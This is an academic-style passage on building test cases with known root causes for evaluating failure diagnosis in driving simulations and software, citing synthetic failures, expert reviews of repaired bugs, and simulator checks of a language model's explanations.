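A tester can score a diagnosis only if the root cause is already known. Pathak and Krishna argue that the true causes of real failures are unobservable, which is why they created their own failures. Their claim may be too strong for software, where a repair can provide good evidence of the cause, but it raises a serious difficulty for Gilpin's plan to use tasks instead of data, because a debugging task still needs failures with reliable answers.

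A tester who creates failures in a simulator knows their causes, but these failures have the same weaknesses as inserted errors. Participants may also learn to recognise the tester's methods. In one group of Pathak and Krishna's failures, an image classifier identified the cause with 99.8% accuracy because one of the causes moved a container. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% when the camera angle changed. If every camera fault in a driving test happened in rain, a person could score well by looking at the weather. The tester should vary such details independently of the cause and reserve some roads and conditions for the final test.

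Past failures that engineers have repaired are more realistic test cases. Seegers and colleagues had two experts compare the machine's explanations of 12 such failures with the known repairs. One expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. In three cases, the machine had located the right code but neither expert accepted its explanation. Knowing the repair is therefore not enough to determine whether an explanation is correct.

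Asking participants to choose from a fixed list avoids much of this disagreement, but gives them possibilities they might not have thought of. Another approach is to have the pair propose a repair and then rerun the simulation. Similarly, *Bug2Scenario* (2026) treats a language model's account of a driving failure as a candidate and checks it with rules and a simulator.

A successful repair can still leave the root cause uncertain. In the roadworks example, leaving a wider gap around every cone would protect the woman without correcting her label. The tester would need to try the repair on other scenes with the same fault, such as a partly hidden pedestrian crossing the road, where a wider gap around cones wouldn't help.
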